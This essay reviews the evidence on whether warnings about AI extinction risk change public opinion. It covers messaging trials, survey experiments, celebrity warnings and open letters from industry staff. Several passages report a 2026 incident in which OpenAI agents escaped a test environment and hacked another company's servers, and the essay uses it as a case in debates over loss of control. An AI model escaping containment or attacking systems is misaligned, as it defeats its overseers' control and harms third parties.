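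*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by an entrepreneur, makes a similar case. It contrasts a London protest by PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on AI extinction risk, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people came to the protest, while more than 1,800 signed the petition, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is uneven because signing a petition takes far less time than travelling to a protest. Better evidence comes from a British trial by the Social Change Lab, which found that warnings of extinction did the least to make people willing to act. But the entrepreneur concedes that ControlAI's three-person team used such warnings to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back safety measures. Warnings of extinction may therefore work better on legislators in a meeting than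 on the public.

The Existential Risk Observatory reasonably replies that most people have not yet heard the message. Barten put awareness at about 15% of Americans after the 2023 statement and extensive media coverage. The lack of a mass movement could therefore mean either that the message does not work or that few people have taken it in. Official channels could help only with the second problem.

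Even people who favour warnings attribute much of the change in opinion to events. A writer for the Existential Risk Observatory thinks that faster AI progress and the "rogue AI summer" of 2026 may have caused the latest rise in awareness. That summer, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into another company's servers. 80,000 Hours also expects future incidents to cause sudden increases in public worry. If they are right, a government that spends its budget on adverts in a quiet year may achieve much less than one that is ready to explain an incident the day after it happens.

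Events and messages are often hard to tell apart. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that this alerted lawmakers around the world. Coxon's statement was a warning, but it became news because he had given up his job, which a minister repeating it in a leaflet would not have done.

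Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes a similar reaction when Alexander Wang, Meta's head of AI, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence. Within a day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari were calling for urgent action. But Ansari asked how many more AI engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress, which suggests that earlier warnings had already persuaded her.

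The essay *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* discusses moments when an audience becomes worried enough about extreme AI risks to make strong measures possible. It argues that raising the alarm could make such a moment come sooner, but that even one among influential people would not be enough to get any particular policy adopted.

### Why an official warning might mislead

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because people will come to get all their information through AI.

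An official warning could make that danger worse. If a government told people that AI might escape human control, frightened voters might support strict licences for AI developers. A large company could pay the lawyers and testers needed to obtain one, but a university or a small firm could not. After a few years, a handful of companies might run the assistants through which most people get their news. LeCun's argument does not require anyone to have planned this. TVW reports that other sceptics also worry that talk of doomsday could lead to rules that favour the technology giants.

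The argument is weaker against some warnings than others. The licences in *AI Policy Proposals* would apply only to frontier models, the most advanced systems, which small firms rarely build. The same document proposes banning research that makes frontier AI more capable, and the leading companies seem unlikely to profit from such a ban. A government could also describe the danger without proposing licences.

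The media scholar Nolan Higdon argues in Random Lengths News that fear of AI is "far too friendly to AI" because it assumes that the systems are on their way to human-like intelligence. He thinks companies need people to believe this. He says OpenAI projects $115 billion in debt by 2029, the year it expects to reach both human-level AI and profitability. In his view, the real danger is that people hand important decisions to unreliable software, and he asks them to stop "treating corporate marketing as prophecy".

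Higdon has a point about incentives, since a product that might overthrow humanity sounds powerful. But companies can profit from true claims as easily as false ones, so the motive does not settle whether the danger is real. The charge also fits Coxon poorly, since he had left the industry, and ControlAI poorly, since a ban on superintelligence would leave the companies with less to sell.

Higdon and Miotti both cite the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test. Miotti treats the breakout as a sign that people could lose control of more powerful systems, while Higdon says it proves that AI cannot follow basic instructions and that nobody should deploy it in important roles. Neither would object to an official who said only that AI agents had ignored their limits and attacked a company, but the two would disagree if the official added a forecast about superintelligence.

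Experts disagree about such forecasts. *AI Policy Proposals* asks governments to "establish a ground truth" about AI risk, but one recommendation earlier it calls the lack of academic consensus on extinction "deeply problematic". Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligence, told TVW that the median view in a survey of AI researchers is roughly a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. That result could be reported as "experts say AI could kill us all" or as "half of the researchers surveyed put the chance at 10% or below", and the two descriptions would leave readers with very different impressions.

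The essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* questions whether governments should use any such number. It cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting to argue that specialists overestimate the dangers in their own field and that forecasts more than five years ahead are almost useless for policy. It also questions whether governments should "divert public energy" to risks that nobody can quantify. Governments prepare for some risks that are hard to quantify, such as new pandemics, but pandemics have happened before. The essay notes that human extinction has not, but admits that this is only mild comfort.

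The philosophers and risk researchers who study these dangers may also hold values that most people do not share. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk*, a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, that an influential approach in the field defines existential risk as the loss of enormous future value, not simply as human extinction. On that definition, a future in which humanity survived but never reached its potential might count as a catastrophe. They also warn of "response risk", the danger that experts recommend measures that do more harm than good.

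A government could avoid the first problem by talking only about deaths. Cremer and Kemp's remedies include being open about assumptions and making the field's judgements more democratic, which would require telling the public more. Their criticism therefore counts against a leaflet that presents one school's conclusions as settled, but could support a citizens' assembly that hears from several schools.

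The remaining worry, known as the distraction hypothesis, is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms such as fraud or biased hiring software. Experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, which the entrepreneur's essay cites, found no drop in concern about immediate harms. The hypothesis could still be true of legislators or newspapers, which have limited time and space.

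### Five questions that evidence could answer

Some of this dispute is about values, such as whether people have a right to hear about a danger that experts disagree on, but much of it depends on five factual questions.

1. Do warnings change what people believe? Barten needs them to raise awareness, while 80,000 Hours needs them to raise salience, which may be much harder. Trippenbach and colleagues would have to reconsider if a message about extinction made people as willing to act as a message about jobs.

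2. Does the messenger matter? If people respond the same way to a government and a charity that use the same words, the practical case for an official campaign rests on reach. If people trust their government less than they trust scientists, ministers might do better to pay for the campaign and let scientists speak.

3. Do the effects survive outside a study? Barten's small surveys suggest that only about half of the new awareness among his readers lasts. Those people had read the whole article, whereas many households would throw a leaflet away.

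4. Do events matter more than messages? Answering this means separating an incident from the warnings that follow it, and Coxon's resignation shows how tangled the two can be.

5. Do warnings distort? They could draw concern away from present harms, or leave people more certain of catastrophe than the experts are. Survey experiments can test both. They cannot test LeCun's fear that the resulting laws would concentrate control of AI, because that depends on what legislators and companies do after the public has become worried.

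## Does a warning about AI change what people think?

People who have just read a warning about AI usually report more worry than they did before, or than people who read no warning. The size of the difference depends heavily on how researchers measured it, and the weakest study designs produced the largest figures. The studies tested warnings about AI, but none came from a government. Newspapers, campaigners and academics wrote them, and in most cases researchers paid participants to read them.

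### Asking people whether they changed their minds

The easiest way to test a warning is to show it to people and ask whether it changed their minds, as *Effective AI Outreach* did in a pilot experiment. Participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned about those risks, including 21% who were "much more concerned", and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation of AI.

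These figures do not show that a government could persuade four-fifths of the country with a three-minute leaflet. Participants judged from memory how much their views had changed, and since they had just read about catastrophe, they could guess which answer was expected. Someone who had worried for years might also choose "more concerned" just to express that worry. Asking the same question before and after the warning removes the reliance on memory, but participants may still give the answer they think is expected (the demand effect).

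### Before and after an article

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory ran ten surveys, each with 50 people living in the United States or the Netherlands. Participants ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do so. They then read a news article or watched a video about the danger from AI and answered the same questions again.

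Depending on the article or video, between 26% and 64% of participants showed higher awareness afterwards, with an average of 40%. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

The awareness result is less impressive than it sounds. It counts participants who ranked AI higher the second time, or who added it to a list that had left it out, but doesn't subtract those who moved AI down. Someone who has just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity will probably mention AI when asked to list things that could wipe out humanity, whether or not the video convinced her. The estimated chance of extinction is a better measure because the average falls if people become less worried.

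In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more articles and videos on 350 Americans, 50 for each item, and added a question about concern on a scale from 0 to 10. An item from The Economist raised awareness in 52% of its group. Items from CNBC and CNN each raised it in 48%, as did a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. The two Fox News items raised it in about 30%. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets work better, since more than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups.

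With groups of 50, much of this difference could be luck. The margin of error on a share p in a group of n people is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For The Economist's 52%, that is 14 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 66%. The gap between The Economist and Fox News is 26 people out of 50 against about 15.

The standard error of that gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one sample to another, is √(0.52 × 0.48/50 + 0.30 × 0.70/50) = 0.096, so the 22-point gap is about 2.3 standard errors. If the Observatory had picked these two items in advance, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. But seven items make 21 possible pairs, so even if all seven were equally effective, about one pair should pass the usual 5% test by luck. In groups this small, the gap between the best and worst of seven equally effective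 items would average about 19 points, compared with the 22 observed.

Both Fox News items ranked near the bottom for raising awareness, which is some evidence of a real gap. Together they raised awareness in about 30 of 100 people, compared with 98 of 200 for the four best items, a difference of about 3.3 standard errors. However, these groups were chosen after seeing the results, which makes any gap seem firmer than it is. The items also differed in content, length and speakers, so even a real gap would not show that the outlet caused it. The ranking also depends on the measure. The Fox News video raised the average estimate of extinction risk by about 8 points, roughly as much as The Economist did, while Yudkowsky's article raised it most, by 11.

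The evidence for an overall rise in concern is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the items. Each of the seven items increased average concern, by 0.7 to 1.5 points out of 10. Sampling error is unlikely to explain all seven increases, but without a comparison group, part of the rise could be a demand effect, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid surveys. A commenter on the 2022 results pointed out that its users lean educated and liberal, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The sponsor, which ran both tests itself, also had an interest in the result because it exists to spread this warning. One of the seven items in 2023 was a Time article co-written by the sponsor's founder, Otto Barten. That article produced one of the smallest rises in the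 estimated chance of extinction, about 4 points, so there is no sign that anyone tilted the test in its favour.

### An hour with the argument

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares an audience's answers to an anonymous poll taken before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then interviewed him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

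Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 completed both polls. In each, they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Kestin and Soares use the midpoints to present this as a rise from 50% to 70%.

Most of that 20-point jump comes from the width of the ranges. The median is the answer of the 45th person when all 89 are ranked by their answers. It jumps from 50% to 70% when that person's estimate crosses 60%, even if the estimate only moved from 58% to 62%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Sixty-one per cent of people gave the same answer both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

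People less familiar with the arguments were more likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, 9 raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 7 raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

This is encouraging for an official campaign, since most households know little about the arguments. But with only 15 newcomers, the true share who would move up could be from about 36% to 80%. They had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject, unlike most people who receive a leaflet.

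The audience was already unusual before Soares spoke. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to a similar question, far below the audience's starting mean of 50.5%. Before the event, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so agreement had little room to rise. Afterward, 96% agreed, but the share who strongly agreed rose more, from 73% to 85%.

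Harvard's library and Division of Science hosted the event with a local bookshop. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book it promoted and the study, which had no comparison group. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees chose to come and may have felt pressure to report more worry after the talk.

### A dummy argument about music

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young used a dummy argument, a check that the before-and-after tests lacked. They showed each American participant one of eleven arguments. Ten were that AI might threaten humanity, and the dummy was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read their argument, rated how compelling it was and gave a new estimate. The results are in *What happens if you present 500 people with an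 argument*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

In the main poll of 500 people, 100 (20%) raised their estimates, 75 (15%) lowered them and 65% did not change. The difference between the number who moved up and the number who moved down is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points. If Grace had left out the people who lowered their estimates, as the Observatory's awareness measure did, she could have reported that the arguments raised concern in a fifth of readers.

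The music argument ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates but third from the top for how compelling people found it. Each argument had only about 45 readers, so the exact rankings are mostly noise. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people's ratings of how compelling a message is predict whether it changes their beliefs.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. Participants read that experts gave human extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", but their own average estimate beforehand was already 24%, and the median was 11%. A commenter on the results suggested that some people may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' number. If so, a government leaflet that quoted a 5% risk as a warning might reassure a reader who had guessed 20%.

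In the first round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When the counterarguments were removed, estimates rose overall. The sample is very small, but the first round is closer to the conditions of a real campaign than any study in which people read an unanswered warning, since critics would reply on the day of the launch.

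Grace describes the poll as small and "scrappy", done without careful analysis or error checking, and names no outside funder. She found that people gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number or moved a slider. Many respondents probably had no fixed estimate before the poll.

### Articles given to random groups

In a May 2024 survey experiment funded by Georgia State University, researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a one-sentence definition of AI. They then randomly assigned some to read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks and others to read a matching article on its benefits, while a large comparison group read nothing more. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. On education, for instance, the positive article described personalised learning, while the negative one warned that students might no longer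 learn to write.

On a scale from 1 to 7, readers of the negative article rated AI's likely effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life 0.80 points lower than the comparison group did. Their support for developing AI was 0.67 points lower. They rated federal regulation as more important, but by only 0.21 points, equivalent to about one reader in five moving up one point.

The positive article had weaker effects. It raised expectations of AI by 0.40 points and support for its development by 0.24, and it did not change views on regulation. Ministers often mention AI's benefits and risks together, but nobody in the experiment read both articles, so it cannot show how people respond to a mixed message, including whether the risks would influence them more.

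The negative article also reduced participants' confidence in science's ability to solve problems by 0.22 points, an effect governments might not want. Agreement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications rose by 0.31 points.

The main weakness is how the researchers handled inattentive readers. They removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to read, so its impatient members stayed in. That left 1,330 people in the comparison group, against 877 for the negative article and 829 for the positive one. If impatient people also care less about AI, part of the measured effect comes from who remained in each group. The researchers also excluded people who failed an attention check, so the results apply to people who were paying attention, while a government campaign's audience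 also includes people who are not.

The length of a warning seems to matter too, and a slogan on a bus shelter is closer in length to a single sentence than to a 400-word article. In an earlier American experiment, support for developing AI was 55% among people who saw one sentence saying that AI brings dangers and might even end humanity, and 58% among people who saw no message.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it. The researchers gave 718 Americans reading packets about either chatbot technology or recommendation systems, the software that suggests videos and products. Some packets used human terms, such as how models "think", while others described the same facts in neutral language. The human-like wording made little or no difference on nearly every measure,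 including views on who is responsible for harm and whether people could lose control of AI.

Another 97 people read a packet called "Doomsday", a set of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 37 for safety testing and more than 147,000 for AI's effect on society. These factors indicate that a change almost certainly happened, but they do not measure its size.

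The results for loss of control were inconclusive, which is surprising for a packet about catastrophe, possibly because participants rated different statements on this topic before and after reading. A shift in opinion may therefore have been hard to separate from a difference in the questions. Part of the drop in confidence on safety testing could also come from the change in questions. The measure of AI's effect on society is the cleanest because it used a single question. The evidence favoured no change in opinion on the replacement of human workers.

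The researchers assigned the packets at random, but their "Doomsday" result compares the 97 readers' answers with their own earlier answers, not with those of people who read neutral packets. They have published their data, so anyone could make the stronger comparison. The US National Science Foundation and a South Korean government programme funded the research, and neither has an obvious interest in making warnings about AI look effective.

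These results suggest that governments should spend less time on whether a leaflet says AI "decides" or "calculates", and more on which dangers it describes.

### Which warnings people say would move them

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages about different dangers of AI to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They used a method called maximum difference scaling, in which 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. For each question, respondents saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling.

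Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Because respondents had to choose between messages, they could not rate everything as important, but the results only rank the messages. They don't show how many people the top message would persuade or how many the bottom one would worry. Nobody measured respondents' beliefs before and after they saw the messages, and the popularity of the music argument in Grace's poll is a reason to doubt that the most compelling message changes the most minds.

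Each theme's score depended on just three sentences. One message about mental health, in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality, did so badly that it lowered the average for its whole theme. Without it, that average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. Different sentences about extinction might have done better, although the extinction theme came last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

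The strong result for jobs may not translate into political action either. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely linked the threat to politics. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they argue for building public pressure through everyday concerns, so they had a stake in the outcome.

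The Social Change Lab's British trial, reported in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, has a better design. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, and the researchers published their analysis plan in advance. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scores are relative to the most effective message. If so, the extinction message did much worse than the environmental one but may still have made some people more willing to act.

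Extinction ranked last in both the British trial and the American test, but jobs ranked differently. One reason may be that Trippenbach's six themes did not include the environment, so jobs were not ranked against it. The countries and measures also differed. A government should therefore not assume that the best message in one country will be the best in another.

The trial also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which is a problem for ministers who want people to be "alert but not alarmed". *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding page for Social Change Lab's research on AI messages, lists the organisation's donors over the previous year, including the craigslist Charitable Fund, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund. Some of these donors support climate campaigns, and the environmental message did best in the trial, but the researchers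 published their analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to favour a result.

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that a real example can make the larger dangers of AI more believable. The research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to conservative and liberal Americans, who used dials to record their reactions. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script, which relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

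In August the researchers replaced those warnings with the story of the OpenAI agents that escaped a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that dangers people had dismissed as fearmongering now seemed plausible.

This is a useful hint for governments, which could explain a real incident without forecasting anything. But the document doesn't give the number of participants or any scores. The researchers also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, for example by admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not account for all of the improvement. Engagious does not say who paid for the research.

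Information about AI may also change opinions more than experience of it does. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm. Weeks later, the experience had made little difference to their views on the use of AI in government decisions, while factual information shifted them significantly. The experiment was about accepting AI in government, so it is only loosely relevant to warnings.

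### How large the effects are, and on what

The studies used different scales, so the table shows each change as a share of the full scale. For example, a scale from 1 to 7 spans six points, so a change of 0.80 is 13% of the scale.

| Study | What people read or heard | What the researchers measured | Change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | One short argument | Estimated chance of extinction or disempowerment | +1.3 points of 100 | 1% |
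| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | A talk, interview and questions | Estimated chance of extinction or disempowerment | +6 points of 100 | 6% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, December 2022 | An article or video | Estimated chance of extinction | +6.8 points of 100 | 7% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | An article or video | Concern, from 0 to 10 | +0.7 to +1.5 | 7–15% |
| Survey experiment, May 2024 | A 400-word article on risks | Expected effects of AI, from 1 to 7 | 0.80 more negative | 13% |
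| Survey experiment, May 2024 | A 400-word article on risks | Support for developing AI, from 1 to 7 | −0.67 | 11% |
| Survey experiment, May 2024 | A 400-word article on risks | Importance of federal regulation, from 1 to 7 | +0.21 | 3.5% |

Only the 2024 experiment compared readers with people who had read no article, so its figures deserve the most weight. There, a warning moved general attitudes to AI by about a tenth of the scale. Among the same readers, support for regulation moved about a third as much. In the 2022 and 2023 tests, concern and estimates of extinction risk rose by similar or smaller amounts.

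Warnings likely have a small effect on support for regulation in part because many people already want it. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and substantial demand for government intervention, even though people knew little about the technology. In the focus groups, participants supported all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. People can want safety tests because of fraud or children's chatbots without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

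Distrust may matter too. Conservatives in the focus groups accepted specific rules but disliked "more regulation" as a general idea, and some liberals feared companies would break the rules or officials would enforce them badly. A warning can convince people like these that AI is dangerous without convincing them the government can do much about it.

There is much less evidence that warnings change what people do. More than a quarter of participants in the British trial signed a real petition for AI regulation, but without the figure for people who read no warning, it is unclear how many signed because of it. Research on persuasion by chatbots suggests that attitudes are a poor guide to action. In two experiments with nearly 15,000 people, chatbots that tried to persuade participants on various issues raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found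 no correlation between a chatbot's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour. Giving people information changed their attitudes, but there was no sign that it changed their behaviour.

A national campaign would also reach only part of the public. If 30% of adults read a government leaflet as carefully as the participants read the negative article in 2024, and it changed their views as much, average support for regulation would rise by 0.30 × 0.21 = 0.06 points on the seven-point scale. That is equivalent to about one adult in sixteen moving up one step, before any of the effect fades or critics reply.

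## What happens when technology entrepreneurs give the warning

The most famous warnings about AI have come from people who build it or invest in it, and from scientists known for other work. A government that campaigned on the larger dangers would address people who had already heard about them from Elon Musk. Studies of these warnings are direct evidence about messages on AI, but not about messages from governments. They rely mostly on tweets, letters and polls, which are weaker evidence of cause than experiments.

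### How AI risk came to mean extinction

In 2014 Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told his millions of Twitter followers that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Elon Musk's Fear of AI Is Misguided*, he had just read a book on the subject. That October, at an MIT symposium, he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Kedmey (2014) reported that he also called for an international framework to regulate AI. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end mankind.

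The following May, Krakovna (2015) complained on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, that the media focused relentlessly on Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates. She directed readers to a list of what prominent AI researchers thought. But the list included only researchers who had made strong statements about extreme risk or very rapid progress, so it showed that some experts were worried but not how many.

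*The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, Neri and Cozman's study of Twitter from 2007 to 2018, found that the image of AI risk was mostly existential and became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014, when Musk and Hawking gave their warnings. Because no disaster could explain this, Neri and Cozman call the experts the "real movers" of how people perceived the risk.

In the social amplification framework, experts usually pass on a signal about a hazard, but here they seem to have created it. Neri and Cozman also describe effects beyond Twitter, such as new companies and institutes and a White House policy initiative.

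In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) calls these people "expanding experts", meaning that they are eminent in one field and speak with authority about another. Hawking, for example, knew a great deal about black holes, but Galanos considers such figures' knowledge of AI questionable. He compiled a chronology of their statements in the press from 2014 to 2018 and traced their influence on policy documents in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. He found that AI experts were largely absent from these debates, and recommended that governments include them when making policy.

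If Galanos is right, a government that warns about AI may be repeating to the public what it picked up from celebrities in the newspapers. His evidence is stronger on where officials found their ideas than on whether those ideas changed any decision, since a report can cite a famous warning and then recommend what its writers already wanted. He has since lectured on existential risk from AI as a social construction, an idea whose meaning is shaped by the groups that use it. That could explain why the phrase caught on, but it does not show whether the danger is real.

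A later example fits his account only in part. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes how Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, echoed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. Outsiders did not write that statement, and its signers included leading AI researchers. They may not have spoken for their field, however. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam at University College London, describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers which suggested that extinction was not a major concern for them.

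### Whether the tweets reflected public concern

Twitter data measure attention, and a joke about killer robots counts as much as a sincere worry. People who tweet about AI also differ from the general public. Suppose 1% of adults tweet about AI, once each, and the share of their tweets that mention extinction rises from 5% to 50%. The discussion of AI on Twitter would look very different, but only 0.45% of adults would have changed what they wrote about.

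Popular culture is another possible cause besides Musk's warnings. *The Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Neri, 2020), a book that followed the Twitter study, describes how comics, television and films converged with the public lectures of figures such as Hawking and Musk. Films about murderous machines had existed for decades, so they cannot easily explain a change at the end of 2014, but they may explain why a remark about demons spread so quickly once a famous person made it. Neri and Cozman acknowledge that showing how the idea spread would take a further study of the network of people who passed it on.

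Surveys from the same years found a different worry, that services would become dehumanised. *Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025) compared questionnaires answered by 1,013 people in 2018 and 1,000 in 2021 with about 7.5 million tweets. Concern about risks such as dehumanisation was constant, at 86%. People can have this worry without fearing extinction. However, the study focused on privacy, cybersecurity, trust in government and acceptance of online devices, so its respondents may have had little chance to mention extinction.

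The best evidence against a large effect on the general public is Barten's figure of about 15% awareness among Americans, which dates from after the 2023 statement, nearly nine years after Musk's remark about the demon. Musk and Hawking probably shaped how people who already talked about AI described its dangers, but there is little sign that they made most people think about the subject at all.

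### From famous outsiders to company staff

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on companies to take a six-month pause from training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter gathered more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. Journalists wrote mostly about Musk and the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, and treated the other signers simply as supporters.

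For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signers of the letter, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

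The signers wanted to draw attention to AI's dangers, but they often ranked those dangers differently from the letter. Some hoped to give developers an excuse to be cautious, or to push regulators to act. Others wanted the public to hear about misinformation, phishing emails, job losses and people growing attached to chatbots. Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but signed because its main signers gave it "a potential for public impact". A newspaper reader who saw hundreds of expert names under a letter about losing control of civilisation would have been misled about what those experts feared.

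Only about a quarter of the people contacted for the study responded, and signers with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. The study was coursework and was not peer reviewed, but every interviewee read and approved how it represented them.

After 2023, more of the warnings came from inside the companies. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation when they speak about serious risks. They said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking out, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. If they were right, the public heard fewer warnings than the staff would otherwise have given, and employees' silence is poor evidence that they feel safe.

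Outsiders also kept issuing public statements. In October 2025, one from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. According to the Center for AI Safety, the more than 50,000 signers included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and right.

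In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a 38-page essay warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage without quick and intelligent intervention (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). Six months later, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had felt the breach "viscerally" and that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

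A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). These tools would let the world slow AI development if AI systems began to improve themselves faster than people could understand or control them, but the employees did not ask anyone to slow down now. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

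In September, the state lawmakers who wrote three AI safety laws adopted the phrase in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordinated initiatives to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Galanos describes this kind of influence, but these lawmakers were already concerned about AI safety, since they had passed their laws before the statement existed. The companies' staff gave them a slogan and perhaps some confidence.

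Amodei then called for a slowdown himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He argued that companies were developing AI too fast to understand how it works, according to *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?* ("Fear of AI is growing. Do we have four years left?") on the Polish news site Interia. Musk and Altman supported him.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits. He was responding to a claim that an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him calling colleagues in the industry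 "lazy" for treating superintelligence as inevitable.

### A warning that may also be an advertisement

A chief executive who calls his own product dangerous seems to be speaking against his interests, which should make him believable, but he might also be boasting about its power. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that executives who play up AI's power, and even its dangers, encourage people to think only a handful of firms can be trusted with it. That helps them raise money, though it frightens consumers. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement" for his company.

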